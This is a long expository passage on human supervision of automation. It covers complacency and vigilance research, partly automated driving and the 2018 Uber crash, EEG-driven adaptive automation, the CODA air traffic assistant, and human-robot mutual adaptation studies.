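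One result from the original experiment does not fit easily with the attention account. If people with the constant computer had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick and the pumps, they should have done those jobs better, but they didn't. Perhaps they were already doing them about as well as they could, or the measures were too crude to pick up a small improvement. The spare attention may also have gone to neither task.

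The most obvious possible explanation is that people's minds wander. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots flew an approach to landing in a simulator, and the researchers asked them at set points what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more when they had more automation and nothing to do to the controls. This weakens the common argument that automation frees pilots to plan ahead, because some of the freed attention went to matters unrelated to the flight.

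It is harder to show that mind wandering causes complacency. Across studies of many activities, people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time, so an autopilot can't be the only cause of mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that a pilot who trusts the machine may let her thoughts drift, or that drifting thoughts may make it easier to become complacent, and say more data are needed to tell which comes first. This explanation also fits poorly with the single-task result, in which people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very well even though they had the most freedom to daydream.

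Real accidents don't clearly distinguish between these explanations either. The crew of an Eastern Airlines jet that crashed in 1972 had become preoccupied with a cockpit indicator light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. This resembles the multitask experiment, since the crew had an absorbing second task and a machine that was supposed to hold the altitude. Gouraud and colleagues also cite a study of US aviation incident reports, in which 77% of incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a failure to monitor is one of the main reasons for suspecting over-reliance.

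### When checking less makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call operators complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for safety investigators, quotes their complaint that the word blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. Moray and Inagaki reasoned that an operator with several things to watch should check each one only as often as needed, which for a very reliable machine is rarely. Even an operator who checks everything at the ideal rate will therefore miss some failures.

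A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a machine's failures persist until someone checks. Each check costs the operator k (in time taken from other work), failures occur at a rate of λ per minute, and an unnoticed failure costs h per minute. If she checks every T minutes, then checking costs k/T per minute. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so failures cost λhT/2 per minute. The total is lowest when

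T = √(2k / λh)

Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check and 50 points for each minute that a failure goes unnoticed. To lose the fewest points, she should check every 2 minutes if the machine fails once every 100 minutes. If the machine is 100 times more reliable and fails once every 10,000 minutes, she should check every 20 minutes, a tenth as often. Her total loss also falls to a tenth, but the average failure now goes unnoticed for 10 minutes instead of 1. An investigator who looked only at the failure would think she had become careless, even though she was checking as often as she should.

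The same reasoning complicates the 1993 findings. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only a third of the faults, even if she noticed every one that was present when she looked. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much the joystick and pump tasks matter. The experimenters had told participants to supervise the computer, but also to focus on the other two tasks because the monitoring was automated, so it is hard to say how much checking would have satisfied both instructions.

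*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to settle the matter by calculating the best strategy for a simulation of this kind and comparing it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which suggests they weren't behaving optimally. But they became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made them less efficient as their confidence grew. In the model, the best strategy was also the same at every level of reliability, unlike in the simple formula above. So the answer depends heavily on how the researcher sets the penalties in the model.

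Moray and Inagaki were right that a missed failure is poor evidence of a bad operator. Checking is also a burden. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. But to follow the best schedule for checking, an operator needs to know how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does. If the machine almost never fails, she has little experience from which to learn either. As in baggage screening, a failure may also harm someone else, such as a passenger or a pedestrian.

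### Endsley's conundrum

Mica Endsley wrote in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over when they need to. She called this the automation conundrum. The National Academies explain that by "more automation" she meant that the machine takes on more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels of control, or over longer sequences of tasks.

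The best-known test of part of this claim is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis that pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. More automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload while it worked, but the more of it they had relied on, the worse they tended to do when it failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do.

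This supports Endsley's claim about the degree of automation, but it provides little evidence about the other half of her claim, reliability, which can vary independently of how much a machine does. The complacency experiments are more relevant to reliability. In those experiments, the effect depended on people having other tasks and on the machine behaving consistently.

Experts might also cope better than the laboratory evidence suggests. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and its predictions failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack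 Effect* that the study hadn't properly tested those predictions. If more automation didn't improve the operators' routine performance, the study couldn't show whether such an improvement comes with worse performance after a failure.

That reply is fair, but it also exempts the theory from a setting where it should be useful. A plant manager wants to know what will happen to trained staff in a real control room, and that is still uncertain. Experts can lose track too. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In another, passive controllers remembered less about the traffic as it got heavier.

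The National Academies conclude that operators stay better informed when they share a task with a machine than when the machine does all of it, but generally not enough to overcome the problem. They also expect operators to lose track most when a system handles an entire function, from gathering data to acting.

More reliable automation can still be safer overall, even if its operator watches less. Suppose that one machine makes an error in every 1,000 decisions and its operator misses 20% of the errors, which leaves 200 uncaught errors per million decisions. A better machine makes one error in every 100,000 decisions, but its operator has almost stopped watching and misses 90% of them. She catches only one error per million decisions and misses nine, yet the system is about 22 times safer than the first. The conundrum becomes dangerous when a company puts a machine into service before it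 is good enough to work alone and relies on the operator to catch its errors.

### Partly automated driving

Millions of people now commute in partly automated cars, which maintain their speed and stay in their lane while the driver watches the road and takes over if necessary. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one of the more advanced systems, in which drivers had to interact with the car only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at motorway speeds.

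In driving simulators, attention declines much as vigilance research would predict. In a 2018 study by Eric Greenlee and colleagues, people who monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on. McWilliams and Ward report that people feel less engaged after such drives and that their minds wander more than during manual driving. People also rate the workload as lower than in manual driving. In the laboratory, people doing vigilance tasks rate their workload as high, and the contrast suggests that drivers have too little to do.

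There is less evidence from real roads. Of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward reviewed, only two studied driving in real traffic. One had 22 drivers and lasted an hour, and the other had ten drivers and lasted about 13 minutes. Both were much shorter than the two to four hours that can pass between interventions. Researchers also can't create dangerous failures in traffic to test whether drivers notice, so on the road they mostly rely on indirect measures, such as heart rate, eye movements and responses to harmless test signals.

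These measures don't consistently show a problem. In 2021, Amy McDonnell and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 71 people who drove partly automated cars on US highways, and found no reliable difference in mental workload or visual engagement between automated and manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that automation left drivers with an unhelpful level of workload, while others found no difference from manual driving. Results also differed on whether drivers looked away from the road much more when using automation.

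Real traffic may be more interesting than a simulated motorway, and a driver who could be hurt has a better reason to watch it. Participants in road studies also know that researchers are observing them, often in an unfamiliar car, so these studies are a poor guide to how they will behave after months of routine driving. The on-road evidence therefore doesn't rule out a vigilance decrement, but it goes too far to treat the simulator results as a description of ordinary driving.

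The evidence on distraction is more worrying. McWilliams and Ward excluded studies in which drivers did other things, because they wanted to isolate the effect of having too little to do, but they acknowledge that drivers are more likely to use a smartphone when the car is partly automated. The 1993 experiments suggest why this matters, since steady automation did its harm when people had another task, as drivers do when they use a phone.

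### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The operator had been looking down at her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash.

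The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera faced the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

The operator had a phone in her hand and had stopped watching, so the vigilance decrement is not needed to explain why she missed the pedestrian. Moray and Inagaki's defence does little to excuse her, because a test car on a public road can kill someone within seconds and deserves nearly constant attention. But she was unlikely to learn this from experience if her previous trips had passed without incident. The car also failed in the way Bainbridge had warned about. It kept driving smoothly while its software had difficulty identifying what was in front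 of it, and it gave the operator no useful warning.

### Watching the driver

Carmakers have responded by having the car monitor the driver. Older systems measure small forces on the steering wheel to check that she is holding it, but they don't track where she is looking. Newer ones use a camera to follow her head or eyes. If she seems inattentive, the car reminds her to pay attention, and the reminders become more urgent if she ignores them.

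Many of these safeguards have been weak. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards on 11 of 14 partly automated driving systems as poor, two as marginal and one as acceptable.

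Even reminders that work as intended may train drivers to answer them without continuing to pay attention. In a study that the institute published later in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. They learned the timing of the reminders and responded quickly enough to stop them from escalating, then went back to what they had been doing. The study was small and used only one model of car, so it can't show how common this is, but a carmaker that treats quick responses as evidence of attention could be badly misled.

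From July 2026, European Union rules require all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. At higher speeds, it must react when the driver has looked away from the road for about three and a half seconds. At 110 km/h, the car travels more than 100 metres in that time. The system's camera should detect a driver who is reading a message, but a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else will usually get no warning.

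## Automation that hands work back to an inattentive operator

A warning tells a driver to pay attention but gives her nothing else to do. In the early 1990s, some psychologists argued that people stay attentive to a task by doing it, so a machine should give the task back from time to time when the operator has too little to do. This was a new use for adaptive automation, which engineers had first wanted for taking over work when an operator had too much.

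Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested the idea in 1996, using the same kind of flight simulation as the complacency experiments. Participants again had other tasks while they watched for gauge faults that the computer missed, this time over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and had to find every fault themselves before the computer resumed monitoring. Another group took over only if they had been monitoring the computer badly. For everyone else, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

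All the groups did badly for the first 40 minutes. The people who then spent ten minutes working manually went on to catch significantly more of the faults that the computer missed.

It is not clear why this worked. The participants may have got back into the habit of looking at the gauges. They had also seen how often faults occurred, which may have made them more willing to believe that the computer was missing some. Faults were frequent in these simulations, but outside the laboratory, a controller who takes over from a reliable assistant for ten minutes will probably see none. If the benefit comes from seeing faults, she would get little of it and might even become more confident in the assistant.

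### The loop

A system that returns work to the operator at a fixed time needs only a clock. In 1995, Alan Pope, Edward Bogart and Debbie Bartolome of NASA built a system that instead measured a person's brain activity and used it to assign work to either the person or the automation. A system like this repeats five steps.

The automation first monitors the operator. In the NASA study, scalp electrodes recorded her EEG while she did a set of simulated flight tasks.

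Then it infers her state from the signal. Pope and his colleagues tried several formulas, and the one that worked best was

engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Beta is a fast rhythm that tends to be stronger when people are alert and active, while alpha and theta are slow rhythms that strengthen as vigilance declines. If all three have a power of 20 units, the index is 20/(20 + 20), or 0.50. If beta drops to 15 and alpha rises to 30 while theta stays at 20, the index is 15/(30 + 20), or 0.30.

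Next, the system compares the index with a standard. The NASA system checked whether the index was rising or falling, while other systems compare it with a fixed threshold or with the person's own average.

The system then switched one task, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, between manual and automatic control.

Finally, it has to tell the operator what it has done. If she doesn't know that the joystick is hers again, nobody is steering.

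The researchers also tested whether their index measured engagement at all by running the loop in both directions. With negative feedback, the system gave the person the joystick when her index fell and took it away when the index rose. With positive feedback, it did the opposite, so a person whose index was falling got less to do.

If the index reflects engagement, negative feedback should keep bringing it back towards the middle, with regular switches between manual and automatic control, while positive feedback should push it towards one extreme and keep it there. If the index is only noise, the direction of feedback should make no difference. The ratio of beta to alpha plus theta showed the expected contrast most clearly.

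An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require knowing how engaged the person really is. But it shows only that the index responds to whether she is steering. Her EEG might change because her hand and eyes are moving, even if she isn't paying attention. Pope and his colleagues also didn't test whether the loop helped anyone notice a failure.

Later experiments measured performance. Frederick Freeman and colleagues reported in 1999 that people kept the target centred better under negative than positive feedback. In 2003, Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues compared people whose own EEG controlled the switching with people whose switches were timed by someone else's EEG or at random. The first group performed better and reported less workload. This is fairly good evidence that the timing of the switches matters, but it is evidence about steering, which a person can do well while ignoring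 the gauges.

### Why the loop needs some patience

A loop with a single threshold can switch far too often. Suppose that a system calculates the engagement index every ten seconds and starts with the task automated. The table shows who would have the task under three different rules, given the same readings:

- **One threshold:** the operator has the task whenever the index is below 0.50.
- **Two thresholds:** she gets the task when the index falls below 0.45 and keeps it until the index rises above 0.60.
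- **Delay:** the threshold is 0.50, but the task changes hands only after three readings in a row on the other side of it.

| Seconds | Index | One threshold | Two thresholds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10 | 0.49 | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| 20 | 0.51 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 30 | 0.48 | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| 40 | 0.52 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
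| 50 | 0.47 | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| 60 | 0.44 | Operator | Operator | Machine |
| 70 | 0.43 | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| 80 | 0.51 | Machine | Operator | Operator |
| 90 | 0.56 | Machine | Operator | Operator |
| 100 | 0.61 | Machine | Machine | Machine |

With one threshold, the task switches between the operator and the automation six times in 100 seconds, mostly because of tiny changes in the index. It switches twice with either of the other rules.

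A real loop could also keep switching the task back and forth, even with a perfect sensor, because the operator's index depends on who has the task. Her index should rise when she takes over. If it rises past a single threshold, the machine takes the task back, her index falls, and the cycle repeats. Pope and his colleagues used regular switching as evidence that their index worked, but it would frustrate anyone trying to do a job.

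In this example, the single threshold returns the task after 10 seconds, while the other rules wait 60 or 70. The longer wait hardly matters in a quiet air traffic sector, but it is much too long for a driver drifting out of her lane.

### What should set it off

EEG is only one possible trigger. In the 1996 experiment, participants who took over the gauges at a fixed time improved, and nobody had to measure anything about them. A schedule is also cheap and predictable, but it ignores what else is going on, so it may give the operator extra work at a bad time.

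Designers can avoid this by tying the shift to events, such as an aircraft starting its descent or a group of flights entering a sector. Operators can learn these rules and anticipate the shifts. But these events depend on the traffic, not on how attentive the operator is, and operators usually get bored because there are no events. Designers would therefore have to treat a long quiet period as an event too.

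Another possibility is to estimate workload, for example from the number of aircraft and unfinished tasks. The same traffic can be easy for one controller and hard for another, so some researchers also measure the controller. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, proposes classifying an operator's workload by combining physiological and behavioural data.

Performance is hard to measure in a real control room, though it seems like the most sensible trigger because it is what the employer cares about. In 1996, the experimenters staged the faults, so they knew which ones each participant had missed. In a real control room, a machine would have to find a fault itself to detect that the operator had missed it. Designers can use planted faults or the time she takes to answer routine messages, but these may not reflect how well she would spot a real failure. A performance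 trigger also does nothing until her performance has already slipped.

Physiological measures are attractive because they are continuous and might change before performance does. They are worth using only if a system can infer attention from them well enough.

### Staring and blinking

Operators can stop paying attention in more than one way, and a recent experiment suggests that their eyes may show which. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The screen showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all fluctuated slightly. Occasionally, the autopilot changed one of them by a larger amount for three seconds. Participants had to judge whether this change went in the same direction as the previous one and press a key to accept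 or reject it.

The gap between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed that people would disengage from the task during long gaps and become less vigilant over the session. Cameras recorded their eyes in the four seconds before each change, when the screen showed only the background wobble.

People responded more slowly after long gaps. The fitted slope implies a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest gap and the longest. After long gaps, people also made roughly 10% fewer saccades (quick eye movements from one point to another), and their gaze stayed slightly longer each time it settled. As the session went on, however, their gaze settled for shorter periods, and they blinked more often and for longer.

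Disengaged operators tend to stare and tired ones tend to blink, which is a problem for any system that reduces attention to a single score. Gazes became longer with disengagement and shorter with time on the task, so the two effects could cancel out. A camera that measures only blinks or drooping eyelids could also miss a disengaged operator. The right response may differ too, because a disengaged operator might benefit from something to do, while a drowsy one probably needs a break and could do the extra work badly.

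The evidence that these are two separate states is weaker than the eye data suggest. People did not respond more slowly as the session went on (if anything, they got slightly faster), and their accuracy stayed at about 90%. The researchers argue that this makes fatigue and boredom unlikely explanations for the blinking, but it is also a reason to doubt that vigilance fell in any way that mattered to the task. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of changes that got no response, even though operators who don't respond are the ones a supervisor would most want to identify.

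A system would also have to recognise these patterns as they happen. Ficarella and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from someone's eyes whether her next response would be fast or slow. It was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that returned work whenever this classifier predicted a slow response would be wrong more than four times out of ten. Combining many predictions over several minutes might be more accurate, but the study didn't test this.

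Brain recordings have produced higher accuracy. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of falling vigilance in the EEG of 13 students doing a reaction-time test, then in ten professional air traffic controllers using a realistic simulator. They classified changes in the controllers' vigilance with up to 84% accuracy, and only slightly less accurately with just two electrodes. The 84% and the 56% aren't directly comparable, because classifying a change in someone's general state is easier than predicting a single response. The easier task could be enough for a practical system, as long as operators miss things when they are in the state it detects.

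It is hard to establish whether an operator is attentive. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, combined five signals from wearable devices, including heart rate and breathing, into an index of vigilance and strain. Among 13 trainees, the index changed significantly between the start and end of simulator sessions, while a standard reaction-time test showed no significant change. Among 38 controllers measured before and after real shifts, its change was not statistically significant (p = 0.084).

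The researchers present the trainee result as evidence that the index was more sensitive than the test. It could equally mean that the index detected something that didn't affect performance. The device can distinguish the end of a session from the beginning, but it does not yet show a supervisor when a controller has stopped watching during a shift. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that continuous monitoring still needs validation.

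### Letting the operator decide

Adaptable automation does not have to infer the operator's mental state, because she decides when to take work or hand it over. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman made the best-known case for it in 2007. They compared the operator to a sports coach who calls a play that the team has practised. The operator might tell a group of drones to search an area and leave the details to them, or she might also specify the route. To delegate this way, she has to think about what the machine is doing and what it is good at, which should help her stay involved.

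Miller and Parasuraman accepted that this has a drawback. An operator finds the system more predictable when she, rather than a machine, decides who does what, but deciding adds to her work. In earlier experiments by Parasuraman, Miller and others, people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They generally did better when they could choose between calling plays and directing robots by hand than when they were limited to one method.

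Researchers have also compared adaptive automation, which switches itself, with adaptable automation, which the operator switches, and found mixed results. In 2006, Nathan Bailey and colleagues used NASA's EEG-based engagement index to switch a joystick task between manual and automatic control for some people, while others did the switching themselves. Those with the EEG system were more aware of the gauge readings and reported less workload. However, the researchers tested the two systems in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups might have contributed.

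In a 2012 study by Brian Kidwell and colleagues, people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles had a higher workload when they chose their own level of automation, but they also noticed more changes on the display and felt more confident in their decisions. In the same year, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues trained 36 people to run a simulated industrial process and tested them for four hours. Performance did not clearly differ between adaptable automation, which people controlled themselves, and two adaptive versions. People with adaptable automation managed the system more actively, while those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

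These results don't justify a general preference for either approach. Adaptable automation added to workload in two of the three comparisons, as Miller and Parasuraman expected. Extra workload is a drawback for a busy operator but may help a bored one. Sauer's finding that people managed the process more actively is promising for the same reason, though people who manage a system more actively may still miss its rare failures.

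One objection is that a bored person may not ask for work. Some do, like Bainbridge's night-shift operators who switched their plant to manual, but they presumably knew they were bored. An operator whose attention has drifted to something more interesting may not notice, and until she does, she can't decide to do anything about it.

Adaptive automation can act without the operator noticing, so it can surprise her. Pilots can lose track of an autopilot's mode even when they set it themselves. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A machine that changes modes by itself gives the operator another thing to keep track of. If it hands her a task because she isn't paying attention, she is also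 less likely to notice the handover.

### CODA

The CODA project (Controller adaptive Digital Assistant) combines both approaches. It was a European research project on sharing an air traffic controller's work with an AI assistant, and was due to run from September 2023 to February 2026. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes its design in detail.

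CODA scores the current situation on three scales: how complex the traffic is, how many tasks the controller has, and how much support she seems to need given her mental state. Each score is 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). CODA also predicts each score a short time ahead and takes a weighted average of the present and predicted values. Its overall score is the highest of the three averages.

Suppose the present and the prediction count equally. If traffic is medium now (2) and CODA expects it to be high soon (3), the traffic average is 2.5. If the other two averages are 1.5 and 1, the overall score is 2.5. When the overall score stays above a threshold for long enough, CODA becomes more active. It becomes less active only after the score has stayed below a lower threshold, usually for at least as long. This combines both remedies for constant switching.

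The assistant has three modes, which differ in how much it may do without permission:

- **Manual:** CODA watches and informs, and the controller allocates all the work.
- **Proactive-Light:** CODA offers to take a task, and nothing happens until the controller agrees.
- **Proactive-Strong:** CODA takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it.

CODA can enter the Proactive-Strong mode only when its reading of the controller's mental state is reliable enough. In every mode, it may take on only routine tasks, such as preparing a change to an aircraft's transponder code. It may suggest a change of speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. The controller keeps control of any flight involved in a suspected conflict.

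CODA responds to mental state in nearly the opposite way to the NASA loop of the 1990s, which gave people work when their engagement fell. CODA treats signs of stress, fatigue or low vigilance all as a need for support, so the assistant takes work away. This is sensible for a controller with too many aircraft, but it could leave a drowsy controller on a quiet night with even less to do. Pope and his colleagues expected this kind of positive feedback to be unstable.

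Veyrié and colleagues seem to recognise the danger, because they describe a poor mental state as supporting a shift when traffic or task load is also high. But their formula uses the highest of the three averages, so a poor mental state could trigger a shift by itself. CODA returns work to the controller when demand falls, so she would normally be back in charge of everything in a quiet sector, unless her mental state kept the score up.

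The display shows each flight as a card in the column of whoever is responsible for it, the controller or CODA, and the card moves across when responsibility changes. A small triangle shows whether the system is responding to traffic, tasks or the controller's mental state. When CODA offers or takes a task, a brief message gives the reason, and the controller can ask for more detail.

Controllers influenced these features through three workshops, which included eight experienced instructors, three student controllers and two engineering students in total. They objected strongly to the original five-second veto period and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before CODA had started it, and to see upcoming changes about five minutes ahead. Most of them had little interest in continuous feedback about their own mental state and thought a simple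 fatigue alert would be enough. They warned that controllers would lose their skills if the assistant did too much of the routine work.

The project has tested a prototype with only four controllers. They spent a week in March 2025 working simulated traffic in Madrid, with people playing the pilots over the radio (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*). The prototype divided whole flights between the controller and an AI assistant. Traffic gradually increased in one scenario, decreased in another, and peaked twice in a third.

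Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the flights the AI was handling. According to CODA's announcement of its final validation report, which also covers a smaller simulation, workload also improved. Because there were so few controllers and Bonelli's presentation gives no effect sizes, little can be inferred from either account about what would happen in a working control room.

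The test provides even less evidence about inattention. None of the three scenarios was a long, quiet watch, and Bonelli doesn't describe any staged AI failure that the controllers had to catch. The system's real-time EEG readings were reliable for all the states it measured, according to Bonelli. But its predictions of vigilance and stress were less accurate than its predictions of workload and fatigue, and changed too little over time. CODA may therefore be better at predicting when a controller will be overloaded than when she will stop paying attention.

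## Robots and people that adapt to each other

Operators change as they work with a machine, because they form habits and expectations about what it will do. Engineers who build adaptive automation usually measure the operator but don't account for these changes. In the 2010s, some robotics researchers began to include them in the machine's calculations. Their robots predicted how a person would respond to their actions and used those predictions to choose what to do.

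Most of this research is about shared physical work or games, not supervision. It is still relevant to keeping operators attentive, because an operator has to know what a machine normally does to notice when it does something different.

### Swapping roles

In cross-training, team members temporarily do each other's jobs to learn what the others need from them. Human teams have long used it. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried it with an industrial robot.

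The person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted to place all the screws first, while others wanted each one drilled before they placed the next. The researchers asked 36 participants how they preferred to work, then deliberately started the robot with a different plan.

One group trained by swapping roles with a virtual robot. While the person placed screws, the robot updated its estimate of what she would do in each situation. Then she drilled, and the robot treated her choices as examples of how she wanted it to drill. The other group kept the normal roles and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Both groups then did the job with a real robot.

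The researchers also measured how uncertain the robot was about the person's next move, using the entropy rate

H = −Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, s′) log T(s, s′)

Here T(s, s′) is the robot's estimate of the probability that situation s will lead to situation s′ when the robot acts as the person prefers, and μ(s) is how often s comes up. With logarithms to base 2, a situation with two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two outcomes has a 90% chance, the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

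This uncertainty fell further with cross-training than with ratings. After training, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions that cross-trained participants wanted, compared with 75% in the other group. Cross-trained participants also trusted the robot more to do the right thing at the right time (3.84 versus 2.82 on a five-point scale).

To compare timing, Nikolaidis and Shah looked only at the 20 participants who wanted to place one screw while the robot drilled the last. Those who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds on average, 71% longer than the others. They also spent 7.2 seconds waiting for the robot, compared with 10.2. The paper calls this a 41% decrease, but its averages give a decrease of 29%. (The 41% is how much longer the other group waited.)

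It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from people adapting to the robot. Someone who demonstrates a job gives the robot much more information than someone who only rates its performance, so the cross-trained robot may simply have learned the job better.

Swapping roles also lets a supervisor practise the machine's job, which Bainbridge thought operators needed to do to keep their skills. But people may stop checking a machine that always behaves as expected, as they did in the complacency experiments when the computer's reliability never changed. Nikolaidis and Shah didn't stage any robot errors, so their results can't show which effect would be stronger.

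They did find that the entropy rate differed between people who kept their original preference and people who changed it, and they suggested that this measure might help detect an operator's mistakes. An operator whose moves suddenly become hard to predict may have lost track of the task, or she may have noticed something the robot hasn't detected.

### Insisting or yielding

A cross-trained robot learns its partner's preferences, even bad ones. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues designed a robot for cases where it knows a better plan than the person does.

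In one example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door, which lets its sensors detect the exit, or so that the robot faces the room. The first way is safer, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer the other. At each step, both partners choose a direction. If they choose different ones, the table doesn't move.

The researchers wanted the robot to insist on the better plan only with partners who were likely to switch to it. A robot that always insists will annoy people, but if it always gives in, it will often carry the table the worse way.

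Their bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that the person considers only the last few moves and works out from them which plan the robot seems to be following. If that plan differs from hers, she switches to it with probability α, which the researchers call her adaptability, and keeps her own with probability 1 − α. The full model also gives her a small chance of doing something else. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a later paper on the same task, argues that the limit on memory is especially realistic in fast work, where people have little time to choose.

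The robot can't observe α directly, so it starts with a range of possible values and updates their probabilities after each move. After a refusal to switch, Bayes' rule gives

P(α | refusal) = (1 − α) P(α) / Σ (1 − α′) P(α′)

where the sum covers every value of α that the robot considers possible.

Take a robot that considers only two kinds of partner, an adaptable one with α = 0.8 and a stubborn one with α = 0.1, and thinks them equally likely. An adaptable partner refuses 20% of the time and a stubborn one 90% of the time. If the person refuses once, the probability that she is adaptable becomes

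(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

A second refusal would reduce it to about 5%. If she had switched at the first opportunity, it would have risen to 89%.

The robot then has to decide whether to try again. Suppose the better route earns 10 points, the other earns 7, and each disagreement loses 1 point. If the robot yields immediately, it gets 7. If it insists once more and the person switches, it gets 10. If she refuses, it yields on the next move and gets 6. The robot should therefore insist if the chance that she will switch is above 25%. At the start, this chance is 45% (the average of 0.8 and 0.1), so the robot should insist. After one refusal it is about 23%, and the robot should yield.

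The actual robot did a longer version of this calculation, using five possible values of α and planning for the whole task. It also ignored the first disagreement, because the person hadn't yet seen the robot's choice and so couldn't have refused it.

In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers assumed that each person remembered only one move. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. When a person went back to her original plan, the robot mistook this for agreement with the plan it had been following a moment earlier. In the main experiment, the researchers assumed a memory of three moves, which let the robot recognise that the person was returning to her own preference.

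### Who gave way to whom

In the main experiment, 69 participants did the task online by clicking buttons and watching videos of the table. The researchers told them the table was already turned slightly towards the worse position, to make that option more attractive, and excluded anyone who still preferred the better one. Some participants worked with the robot that estimated α, others with a robot that always insisted, and others with a cross-trained robot.

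Of the participants who worked with the robot that estimated α, 57% ended up carrying the table the better way, compared with 26% of those who cross-trained. The robot that always insisted got everyone to switch, because they couldn't finish otherwise, but participants rated it less trustworthy than the one that estimated α (p = 0.048). Satisfaction with the collaboration did not differ significantly between these two robots. Ratings of the robot that estimated α were no worse than those of the cross-trained robot, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

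The robot therefore persuaded more people without losing their trust. Later experiments by Nikolaidis and others had similar results. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reports that teams did better when the robot and the person both adapted than when only the robot did, and that people continued to trust the robot. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar benefits when robots and people moved around each other and when a robot shared control with a person. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), the robot sometimes guided people against their own preference.

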